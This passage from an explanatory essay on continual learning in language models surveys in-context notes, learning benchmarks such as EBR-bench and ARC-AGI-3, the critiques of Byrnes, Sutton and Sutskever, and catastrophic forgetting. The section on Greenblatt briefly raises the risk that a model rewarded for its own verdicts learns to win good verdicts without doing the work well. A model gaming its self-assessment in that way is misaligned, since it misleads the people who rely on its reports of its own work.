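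Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, isn't so sure. A model can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, look up many millions more, and hand parts of the job to other instances. A trainer can also restart the model from exactly the same state as many times as he likes and try different notes each time. This is an advantage over a music school, but only for tasks that can be repeated, such as a programming exercise, and not for a lawsuit or a quarrel with a supplier.

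Mowshowitz also says that with enough attempts he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. This would avoid changing the model's weights, but the skill would be in the program, not in written notes. If a model can write and keep its own tools, its outside memory can hold much more than advice, at least for work that somebody can turn into a program.

Another difficulty with the example is that all the students are beginners. A frontier model is more like a professional saxophonist who joins a new band. A page about the set list, the keys and the drummer's habits may be all she needs. The objection is therefore strongest for jobs that need an ability the model doesn't already have. It's hard to say how often that happens in much office work. The accountant who can spot an odd invoice at a glance couldn't write down how she does it, but she could leave her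 successor two hundred old invoices with the odd ones marked, and a model might learn a fair amount from those.

Patel's examples from his own work are easier to answer. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions are bad for the first four paragraphs. He rewrites them and the model picks up his style, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Mowshowitz suggests saving the rewritten paragraphs and loading them at the start of the next session. This seems right, since Patel found that a few paragraphs were enough. Claude Code also undid an improvement that Patel and the model had worked hard on, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz would put the reason in a comment beside the code, as a human programmer does, though he didn't know whether that worked yet. Patel replies that software is unusually well suited to such remedies because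 so much of it is text.

### Does learning require compression?

Patel's other main objection is that people remember the gist of what happens to them rather than keeping a growing record of everything. He thinks that discarding the rest helps them generalise, and he points to people who can recite tables of random numbers years after seeing them but struggle with metaphors and abstractions. *Why we need continual learning*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asserts that "real learning requires compression."

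The comparison with unusual human memories proves little about language models, which combine excellent recall of their context with some ability to generalise from it. Amodei remembers giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern by doing a rough linear regression on figures it had never seen. A model that reduces 5 million tokens of work to 10,000 tokens of notes is certainly compressing information too, but people disagree about whether words can hold the useful part. Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, thinks words can't do this for new concepts.

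a16z draws a more useful line. It accepts that in-context learning is enough when the answer, or the pieces of it, already exist somewhere. It expects trouble with new mathematics, with security work against an opponent who adapts, and with knowledge that people can't put into words. An accounts department has little need of new mathematics. It has some need of the other two, because fraudsters adapt and experienced clerks know more than they can explain.

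Epoch AI suggests ways to keep more than a summary. A model could use idle hours to review its recent work and connect it with earlier material, a technique known as sleep-time compute. A developer could also train a compact KV cache to stand in for a long history, which would probably preserve more than prose can. Like a low-rank adapter, the cache would leave the original weights unchanged, but someone would still have to train it on a particular customer's experience.

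Longer contexts also do little to combine what many copies of a model learn. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing power goes into running models for users, and he complains that almost none of this work improves them. If a thousand copies each wrote 10,000 tokens of notes a day, they would produce 10 million tokens, enough to fill the half-window in the earlier example in 72 minutes. The prosaic approach leaves combining these lessons to the next release. Notes keep each customer's details, while general ability improves when the developer trains a new model. The argument for this approach therefore still depends on regular weight updates, and a company that wanted its copies to share what they learned within a day would need another method.

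## How well current systems learn from experience in tests

If long context and written notes are enough, a model with frozen weights should do its tenth task in a series better than its first. Ordinary benchmarks can't test this because their questions are unrelated and the model starts each one with no record of the others. The average score therefore reflects what the model could already do at release. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, points out that a model can score well on them without learning anything from experience.

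A learning benchmark runs each system through a sequence of related tasks twice. In one run the system keeps what it has seen, and in the other it starts each task fresh. The difference between the two scores is the gain from experience.

Suppose two models process supplier invoices for the same company and are scored out of 100. Model A averages 80 when it starts afresh each time and 84 when it keeps its experience. Model B averages 40 when it starts afresh and 64 with experience. An ordinary benchmark would measure only the 80 and the 40. Model A still scores higher with experience, but it improves by 4 points, compared with 24 for Model B.

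Part of that difference arises because Model A had less room to improve. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, correct for this by dividing the gain by the available room:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Model B learned more than Model A, even as a share of the points available to each. It captured 24 of a possible 60 points (40%), while Model A captured 4 of 20 (20%).

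### Continual Learning Bench

The benchmark covers software engineering, database queries, radio spectrum monitoring, disease forecasting, sales forecasting and poker. Its designers needed tasks with a hidden pattern that a model couldn't know from its training but could work out as it went along. They couldn't string together questions from existing tests, because those questions are meant to be independent of each other.

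In the database task, a model answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under unhelpful names. The column that says whether a purchase was verified is called "vrf", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The model may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

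Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory method, averaging five runs of each. These nine show the range:

| Model | How it keeps its experience | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in the context window | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which summarises a long conversation | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically | 20.2% | $18.30 |
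| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A notepad the model writes itself | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a playbook updated after each task | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | A notepad the model writes itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller and cheaper of the two Google models, gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their margins of error don't overlap. This result is roughly similar to the invented example.

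Sonnet and GPT-5.4 both learned less from their own notes than from the full history, which is a problem for approaches that rely on written memory. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems, but their table supports this better for the notepad and ACE than for Mem0, which did as well as the full history at the same price. Keeping the full history was also possible only because each sequence had just tens of tasks. But when the environment changed, Sonnet with a notepad carried knowledge over better than any other system, though it was slower to pick up what was new.

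The gains were clearest in sales forecasting and in spectrum monitoring, where a model has to remember radio transmitters that have gone silent. That task is closer to remembering facts than to acquiring a skill. Even the top system improved very little at poker, which rewards working out opponents' strategies. Systems often failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback.

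The best score was 25.4%, but no learner could reach 100%. Even an ideal learner would have to use queries on the first few database questions, because it would start out knowing nothing about the database. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks have no definition of optimal learning. There is also no human score for comparison, so it's hard to judge how poor 25.4% is.

The results are also getting old. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which gives slightly different figures, still lists 12 systems, with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at the top. Snorkel AI has already added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to a separate leaderboard for professional work. So we can infer little from this benchmark about models released since August 2026.

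### The order of the tasks matters

A low gain can mean that the system failed to learn or that the earlier tasks contained nothing useful for the later ones. *AgentCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, separates these explanations by building sequences in which a later task reuses part of an earlier one, such as a partial solution, a finding or a way of working. It compares these with naive sequences, which are not designed to ensure that anything carries over. The tasks cover coding, research and reasoning about language, and all the systems store their experience in an external memory. The paper also introduces MemProbe, a memory that stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable ones.

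The controlled sequences separated good memory designs from bad ones much more clearly than the naive sequences, which barely distinguished them. It is therefore risky to conclude that agents can't learn when the only evidence is a test that runs existing tasks one after another. But agents often gained little on the naive sequences and on the tasks held back for later, and memory sometimes made their performance worse. Real jobs probably fall between the two kinds of sequence. An accountant's invoices, for example, aren't arranged so that earlier ones prepare her for later ones, but many come from the same suppliers.

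*ContinualSkillBench* orders 100 connected tasks in each of five fields from easiest to hardest. Doing them in sequence generally helped, but how much varied widely by model and field.

### Practising a board game

Epoch AI's EBR-bench comes closer to what people usually mean by practice, because the model repeats the same task. It plays Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness, which Epoch AI chose because it is obscure and needs little spatial reasoning. The benchmark uses the game's five-day opening, which has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours.

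Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on 1 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the rulebook, a card database and a place to keep notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count. Their scores stayed flat over 30 games, far below the 20 objectives an experienced player reached. Newer models outscored those from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher score.

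The models made basic mistakes. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight. They also experimented very little. There are 32 broad types of deck, and the best deck can score perhaps twice as much as the worst, yet every model used a single type in at least half of its practice games.

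Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. This comes close to testing Patel's example of saxophone students who learn only from written instructions. The models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives with the guide, which Epoch AI considered a modest gain from something like an answer key. A later guide with more specific steps had a larger effect. So written advice can help a good deal if it is detailed enough, although a model that follows exact steps for one game has not necessarily become a better player.

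### What changed by October

Epoch AI later introduced a learning score, which is a model's better result from the last two games in a run of ten minus its better result when it plays only two games. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that these scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives in one experimental setting, and other frontier models were gaining two or three.

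This is the best evidence so far that ordinary progress is improving learning from experience. No model's weights changed during the games, and Epoch AI observes that more capable models write better notes and also learn more. A gain of five objectives out of 21 is too large to dismiss, though it comes from one game and a small number of runs. It is less clear whether models keep learning as they play more games. Epoch AI stopped running 18-game trials in September because the extra games had made little difference, but most of those trials probably involved models that were learning almost nothing.

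According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing reports by one of the benchmark's designers, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it lets players avoid most of the planning the benchmark is meant to test. The ban makes sense for a test of general learning, but Astra played within the rules, the best human player in Epoch AI's study used the same card, and employers would usually welcome a legitimate shortcut.

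In that study, 13 people completed the experiment under conditions close to the models'. On average, frontier models now score above the median person. The models' learning scores aren't directly comparable with people's, because Epoch AI measures a person's starting point from their first two games, but a model's from a separate two-game run in which it has to do its best immediately.

Generality Labs, an auditor that Epoch AI hired, found in July that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. It also thought the set-up held the models back. Epoch AI accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most they could learn. Scores also varied with a seemingly minor setting, the point at which the system compacts its context into a summary. When it did this at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of the window, GPT-5.5 scored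 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. GPT-5.5's gain was nearly three objectives, as much as most frontier models gained from practice.

### ARC-AGI-3 and what the harness explains

The software around a model made an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and how things behave, and then plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all the games. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model learns an unfamiliar environment within a session, so it covers only the short-lived part of continual learning.

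ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the game and determine what it sees at each step. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the higher score to claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark, while ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies.

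Those two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort on both harnesses, Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness recovered 35.9 of the 37.3 points Astra had been missing, or about 96%. At low effort the difference was larger, 17.5% against 98.0%. Because the model and the games were the same, the harness explains practically all of the gap. That doesn't mean it explains the 99.9%, since a weaker model might remember every step and still fail to understand the game. Researchers would have to run older models on both harnesses to see how much the harness helps them.

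The result supports the engineering view in one respect. Preserving a model's reasoning between requests is product work (step 1 on the four-step scale), and here it raised a middling score to a nearly perfect one without changing the weights. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to use these features well, which would be step 2 but still far from a new kind of learning system.

The result is less encouraging for written notes. Astra had notes on the Standard harness, and ARC Prize found them unusually precise, with a compact shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves, but they still left out something Astra needed. This agrees with the notepad results from Continual Learning Bench and suggests that a system should keep more of the model's working than a written summary, at least for as long as is practical.

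Astra also learned from very little experience. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games before launch and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. The count excludes thinking between moves, but the result still weakens the claim that language models always need far more experience than people. They seem to need far less when the environment is small and its rules never change. ARC Prize cautions that the games are tightly bounded and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

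In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. Astra built tools for each game, including a maze solver to which it later added rules for combat and moving patrols. These tools served as external memory, as Mowshowitz's saxophone program would.

### Months, tacit skills and changing weights

None of these tests lasts as long as the accountant's first six months, roughly 1,000 working hours. Ten games of Earthborne Rangers would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours. Tasks in ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) run for at least 12 hours, and some run for more than 72. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 44 workdays in which users' corrections change the rules an agent has to follow, but it contains only 934 questions, about 21 a day. An agent could do well on it and still lose track of a job with thousands of small decisions, some of which turn out to be wrong only months later.

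Tests based on actual work are starting to appear. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts agents in simulated workplaces with documents and software, where they must pass each level to unlock the next, and finds that continual learning remains a key challenge. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives an agent a series of machine-learning research projects and measures whether earlier projects change where it starts on later ones, what it tries and how good its final results are. This second test is closer to the work that would matter most for automating AI research.

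Tacit skills are harder to test because a benchmark needs a score that a computer can calculate, so someone has to decide beforehand what a good answer looks like. That works for a sales forecast or a board game, but much less well for an accountant's feeling that an invoice is odd or a video editor's learned sense of what Patel likes. Managing damage in Earthborne Rangers may be the closest these tests come to a tacit skill, since the models knew the rule and still played badly. Even there, players can see the result immediately by counting cards, and few employers give feedback that quick and exact.

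The largest gap in these tests is in systems that update their weights. Asawa and colleagues tested none, though Asawa plans to add weight-updating methods and longer tasks. AgentCL covers only memory stored outside the model, and the models in EBR-bench learn through notes and summaries. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods, including prompting, supervised training, reinforcement learning and context compression, as facts, subject matter and an agent's surroundings change. But outside researchers can't freely retrain the leading closed models, and experimental designs such as Google's HOPE are far smaller. The developer of a frontier model could make the missing comparison by running it through the same 40 database questions twice, once with notes and once with a weight update after every few answers.

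## The argument that language models are the wrong starting point

Some researchers think a model with frozen weights will eventually stop learning, however good its notes are, and a few say developers should start from something other than a language model. People often present these claims together, but the case for updating weights is much stronger than the case for giving up language models.

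### Byrnes's argument about imitation

In March 2026 Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, argued carefully against relying on frozen models. His examples of real continual learning are programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and the deep Q network, which learned to play Atari games. Such a program has one rule for choosing its next move and another for permanently changing its weights in response to the result. It can start from random weights and reach expert level without any examples of expert play. Byrnes thinks the human brain learns in broadly the same way over a lifetime.

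Byrnes distinguishes this from keeping track of information. Suppose a man from 30,000 BC, whom Byrnes calls Grog, gets a database of 1,000 textbooks and has to invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog looks up the safety limits for pulsed lasers but doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a nanosecond is. He would need years of study before the database was useful to him, and that study would change his brain.

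The main argument is that imitation cannot teach a model to keep improving far beyond what it imitated. In pretraining, a language model learns to produce the next token that a person wrote. Suppose a developer trains a transformer in the same way on the record of a deep Q network learning the Atari game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. The developer then freezes the transformer and lets it play on, always making the move that it predicts the network would make next. Byrnes says the transformer would not keep improving over the next 10 million moves to the point of playing far better than anything in that record.

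The deep Q network improves because its code keeps changing its weights. The transformer's weights no longer change, so it would have to use only its temporary internal values to work out what millions of weight changes would have done to a different network. Byrnes accepts that a perfect imitator could do this. His table, simplified here, compares a transformer with Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every possible program and would need an impossibly powerful computer. A forward pass is one run through the network's layers, which produces one token.

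| | Solomonoff induction | A transformer trained to predict the next move |
|---|---|---|
| What it can choose from | Every computable algorithm | Whatever a trained transformer can compute in a forward pass |
| What it has to imitate | A deep Q network that updates its weights as it plays | The same network |
| What it approaches with unlimited data | The deep Q network itself, including its learning rule | The transformer whose forward pass comes closest |

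Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run the algorithm itself for that many steps, with real weights changing, rather than imitate it.

He doesn't claim that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He accepts that a model can imitate a person today, and the same person after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but he doesn't think it can imitate the learning in between. He also accepts that in-context learning can reproduce a few steps of weight updating. He thinks a sealed data center full of future models might match a country of human geniuses for a minute, because people can't form many new concepts in that time. Over a hundred years, he expects the people would found whole new sciences, and he doesn't think the frozen models could.

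### Whether a frozen network can learn how to learn

When a reader pointed out that developers train frontier models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, Byrnes admitted that he had been a bit sloppy and broadened his claim. He now says that no kind of training, including RLVR, can enable a network to carry out a long-running learning algorithm once its weights are frozen. This follows from his reasoning, which never depended on where the weights came from. Imitation was therefore not the important premise, and the dispute is over how much a network can learn while its weights stay fixed.

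Byrnes's main reason for doubt is that learning happens in sequence. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding how to multiply matrices. Inside a transformer, information travels up through the layers and can return to the bottom only as a token the model writes. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it has roughly 80 chances to build one idea on another in a single forward pass. A reader of Byrnes's post stated the limit more formally, saying that a transformer with D layers can carry out at most about D steps of gradient descent in a pass, however long its context.

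But models that reason in writing make many passes, and a million tokens through 80 layers would come to 80 million steps. Byrnes replies that the model sees its notes "with fresh eyes" on each pass, so if it can't follow the linear algebra textbook in its context window, it can't follow its own notes on the subject either. One critic countered that the KV cache can do much the same job as updated weights. Once the model has written a good explanation of a matrix, the cache holds a useful representation of that passage, which the model can draw on when it processes later tokens. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that its own early layers can easily use.

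Neither Byrnes nor the critic has settled the matter. Each token fed back to the bottom of the network carries at most about 17 bits with Llama 3's vocabulary, and only the deep layers of later passes can use what the deep layers stored in an earlier pass. This is a severe restriction, but the model can write as many tokens as it needs and keep the explanations that work. The critic conceded that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach it. Byrnes has therefore given a good reason to expect the method to be slow and expensive, but he hasn't shown that it is impossible.

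Some researchers have tried to produce this ability directly. In a technique called algorithm distillation, they train a transformer on records of other agents learning, in the hope that it will pick up how to learn. Byrnes thinks the published results show the transformer reusing solutions from those records, which is less interesting than learning how to learn. A man who watches his friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game boss may then beat it in two, but only because he has seen how. Byrnes suggests ending the records well before the agent masters the game, then checking whether the transformer goes on to beat the best score in them. One critic cited a paper that seemed to pass this test, but withdrew the example after looking at the graph again. He still thought other work showed models adapting to unfamiliar tasks.

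The gains on Earthborne Rangers and ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence for learning with frozen weights, because the models had to improve at games they didn't know well. Byrnes would probably not count them. When a reader pointed out that models could do programming tasks that take a person eight hours and require finding one's way around new code, Byrnes denied that the models were learning anything. He compared them to someone who has read code day and night for a century and can recombine what he already knows. He may be right, but his position is hard to refute because he could describe almost any success as recombination. His proposed test, which removes all linear algebra from the training data, would be valuable because success on it would be harder to explain that way.

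### What an outer loop would change

If a frozen network can't do this kind of learning, a developer could keep updating its weights. A program outside the model could repeatedly collect the model's experience and fine-tune the weights on it. One reader had long argued, much as Byrnes does, that in-context learning would not be enough, but he reported that this view had made his predictions worse. He said he now leaned towards betting on occasional fine-tuning, or on training the model on its own reasoning.

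Byrnes agrees that a loop like this, including one based on self-distillation, would count as real continual learning. His argument leaves open whether it would work, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. When a reader cited a new mathematics system as counterevidence, Byrnes objected that it relied on software to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without any, though he added that time would tell.

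If he is right about frozen networks, open-ended learning needs code that keeps changing some weights, so step 1 on the four-step scale won't be enough. But his argument is consistent with those weights belonging to a language model, so a new training recipe at step 2 could still work.

The sealed data center also makes the problem look more urgent than it is for most users. In practice, developers release new models every few months, and people outside the data center keep supplying new ideas to train them on. The argument is strongest where new concepts develop in private between releases. Byrnes mentions large company codebases full of complications found nowhere on the internet.

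### Sutton and Javed's big world

Sutton and Javed have a different reason for thinking that learning can't stop. Their "big world hypothesis", which they describe in an interview with Sequoia Capital, is that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. An agent can only approximate the world, so it does best to keep adjusting its approximation to the part it is in now. Sutton thinks the hypothesis is obvious because the world contains other agents. Javed adds that the two largest systems in the world could not model each other, since they would be equally complex. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) extends the point to engineers, who can't anticipate how an agent's design will need to change over a long life.

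*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) tries to prove mathematically that building a bigger model would not solve the problem. It treats the agent as a program running inside a larger computer that also runs everything around it, so the agent is only part of the whole however big it gets. The paper proves that such an agent is equivalent to one that can only partly observe an environment with infinitely many possible states. This is a good reason to think that no agent will ever finish learning, but it doesn't show how much a frozen model would lose over a year of bookkeeping, which is a very small part of the world.

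Sutton and Javed also use the hypothesis to argue against synthetic data, which is training data generated by a program. Javed imagines a drone that navigates by echolocation. A company could hire experts to work out what data would teach this, but the drone could learn it from its own flights. Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that several newer self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation, very effectively. Javed told her to ask how many engineers had built the simulator and corrected it each time it failed to match the road. He has a fair point about cost, but he also concedes that the method can work when a company is willing to pay for it.

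Sutton wants agents to learn from the consequences of what they do. He says no animal learns from examples of the correct output, because nobody can show a child which muscles to move. A child who hears the word "Paris" has to try out sounds until one comes out right. Pretraining gives a language model the correct next token every time. RLVR is closer to what Sutton wants, because the model tries something and is rewarded for the result. But this training normally ends before the model is released.

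The big world hypothesis implies that a system must keep updating, but that system could be a language model. To show that a new kind of system is necessary, Sutton and Javed need the further premise that existing networks can't learn from one stream of experience without ruining what they have already learned. Javed says that updating a whole model on a single example damages its earlier knowledge. Sutton's remedy combines a separate learning rate for each weight with a supply of new random units, and Javed thinks a network has to be trained this way from scratch. If developers can protect the knowledge in an existing model some other way, they don't have to start again. The case against starting from language models therefore depends more on the evidence about forgetting than on the size of the world.

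Sutton and Javed also criticize how current systems handle abstractions. Top athletes form concepts for very specific things they do, often with private names and sometimes with no name at all. Javed said that current systems completely lack this ability to form new concepts from experience and then plan with them. Sutton went further and claimed that the field had no example of a system that learned a model of its world and then planned with it. That claim is too strong, because MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, did both in Go and video games. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions, which is easier to defend.

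Neither of them has shown that the alternative works at scale. Javed expects any new approach to do worse than language models before it does better, and says the big labs can't accept that because they depend on their present products. This could well be true, but he could give the same explanation for a lack of results if the approach were a dead end.

### A system that runs its own training

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) object to how much of the learning people do for the machine. Engineers gather the data, order the training stages, watch the scores and make changes. Once the model is in use, it meets situations that its training data didn't cover. A larger dataset can't fully solve this, because real life always produces rare cases and keeps changing.

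The proposed system has three parts. System A learns by observing, as an infant does when getting used to the sounds of its native language. System B learns by acting, as a child does when learning to walk. System M selects which of the two should be learning and from what. It monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, and it can replay old experiences from memory. An accountant's System M might detect that she keeps misjudging customs codes and prompt her to watch a colleague or practise on last year's invoices.

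System M stays fixed during the agent's lifetime, so something else has to design it. Dupoux and colleagues suggest a process like evolution. A set of parameters φ, comparable to genes, determines M and the starting states A₀ and B₀. The agent then lives in a simulated environment and learns:

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

At the end of its life, the agent gets a score, and an outer process adjusts φ to improve the scores of later agents. Each life provides only one data point, so the method needs millions of lives. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. A million such lives would take 3 × 10²⁹ operations, 300 times the 10²⁷ he expected large training runs to use. Simpler agents in simpler environments would need much less computation, and Dupoux and colleagues say that the method depends on finding more efficient learners.

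Much of this proposal could be built around a language model. The paper lists GPT as an example of System A, and describes the usual training of a chatbot as a long stage of System A followed by a disconnected stage of System B. A developer could write a basic System M as ordinary software that chooses each evening which of the day's sessions the model should train on. Dupoux and colleagues would probably not be satisfied, since they call current methods of adapting deployed models "minor variations over an overall rigid system".

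A new system is necessary only if the three parts have to develop together. Dupoux and colleagues give a reason to think they do. System A needs data from System B's actions, System B needs System A's picture of the world to act sensibly, and System M needs reliable signals from both. This interdependence is a serious difficulty for an agent that starts with nothing. But a pretrained language model already has a detailed, if imperfect, picture of the world, so starting with one solves part of the problem. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a tentative blueprint and say that fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. They report no test of the complete system against a language model with an outer loop.

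### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever argues that models learn too little from what they see. In the November 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. In one of his examples, reported by the Israeli technology news site CTech, a model fixes a bug but introduces another. When the user points out the new bug, the model apologises and brings back the original.

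Sutskever suspects that reinforcement learning makes models too narrow, partly because companies choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to pass. He compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at little else. People seem to need much less practice. TeamDay's *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans* mentions his example of teenagers who learn to drive in about ten hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has spent sixteen years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. A model also brings earlier learning to a new task, but it learned from far more text than any teenager has read.

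This objection is about sample efficiency, not frozen weights. But poor sample efficiency would limit what a model could learn from one accounts department, even if the model updated its weights every night.

Sutskever's claim would require a new system if the weakness came from the pretrained language model itself and no change in training could fix it. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he predicted that models a hundred times larger would be better but not transformed, and that the field was returning to an age of research. These doubts about scale don't establish that a new system is needed, because research could produce a new training method as easily as a new architecture.

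One idea he discussed is a better value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. Without one, a model that works for hours gets no signal until someone scores the final result. An accountant, by comparison, can often tell on the second day that the month's figures won't balance and change her approach. Reinforcement learning already has methods for training value functions, so adding a good one to a language model would be step 2.

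A later result also weakens the claim. In ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level. The gap between how well models and people generalise clearly varies by task, though this result doesn't show that models match people in ordinary work.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt's reply to Patel also applies to Sutton and Byrnes. He thinks people learn at work through a process much like reinforcement learning. If so, a language model can learn from consequences after release, and the developer only has to keep training it. The feedback could come from a colleague or from the model's own judgement of the outcome.

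The two weaknesses he named, unreliable self-assessment and learning too little from each update, could still be hard to fix. A model has to judge its own work reliably even while training rewards it for good verdicts, or it will learn to get those verdicts without doing the job well. Asked by a reader for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more efficient, he said there wasn't great public evidence of recent improvements in the algorithms. He inferred progress partly from the companies' strong incentive to make it, which is weak evidence that the gap will close soon.

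Greenblatt, however, expects AI research to be fully automated before models learn as efficiently as people. He expects the models that automate it to compensate with far more data and computing power, and with lessons that one model learns and every copy can use. If a model could learn as much as the best human learners from the same experience and computation, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would equal more than 3,000 human lifetimes of learning. He thinks this would produce vastly superhuman systems almost at once.

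Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably work for the podcasting tasks Patel had complained about, and that the model could run the process itself. He thought labs hadn't made this an easy feature because other improvements offered more for less effort. One reader replied that AI systems would have to update their weights constantly to automate jobs such as AI research. But he said he would accept short timelines as the default if Greenblatt was right that only tedious practical work remained.

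## Forgetting, and whether it calls for a new architecture

Javed's case for training a new model from scratch depends on how badly new training damages what an existing model knows. A model with two weights is enough to show where the damage comes from.

### Two weights and two tasks

Suppose a model predicts how many days a customer takes to pay an invoice:

days = w₁ + w₂ × f

Here f is 1 for a foreign customer and 0 for a domestic one. Domestic customers take 10 days and foreign customers take 20. The developer first trains the model on domestic invoices only. Because f is always 0 in these invoices, only w₁ affects the prediction. Gradient descent moves w₁ to 10 and leaves w₂ at 0.

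The developer then trains the model on foreign invoices only. At first it predicts 10 days when the answer is 20. Both weights affect this prediction equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount. With a step size of 0.25, they go from (10, 0) to (12.5, 2.5), then to (13.75, 3.75), and settle at (15, 5). The model is now right for foreign customers, but it predicts 15 days for a domestic customer.

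Weights of (10, 10) would have been right for both groups. Gradient descent missed them because any two weights that add up to 20 fit the foreign invoices equally well, and nothing in those invoices shows that the other group also depends on w₁. If the two tasks had used separate weights, training on one would not have affected the other. If the model had only w₁, no training method could have fit both groups. Forgetting can therefore come from tasks sharing weights or from having too few weights, and a larger network may help with both.

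### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network sums that added one, then trained it on sums that added two, and it quickly forgot the first set. Psychologists cared because children learn one thing after another, so a network that couldn't do this was a poor model of how they learn.

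Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes one theory of how the brain copes, in which the hippocampus stores a new memory quickly and the cortex then learns it gradually, mixed in with other experiences. Developers do something similar when they mix old examples with new ones, a technique called replay. If the payment model trains on alternating domestic and foreign invoices, its weights settle at (10, 10).

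Replay seemed impractical as tasks became more numerous and complex, so researchers looked for methods that didn't need the old data. In an article on AI memory, IBM lists two other families of methods. Regularization limits how much important weights can change, and dynamic architectures add capacity for each new skill, much as a low-rank adapter does.

The best-known regularization method is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017. When the network has learned task A, the method records the value of every weight, θ*ᵢ, and estimates how much task A depends on it. Training on task B then minimises

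L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary error on task B. The second term is a penalty that grows as a weight moves away from its old value. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, measures how sensitive the network's predictions on task A are to that weight, and λ sets how important the old task is relative to the new one.

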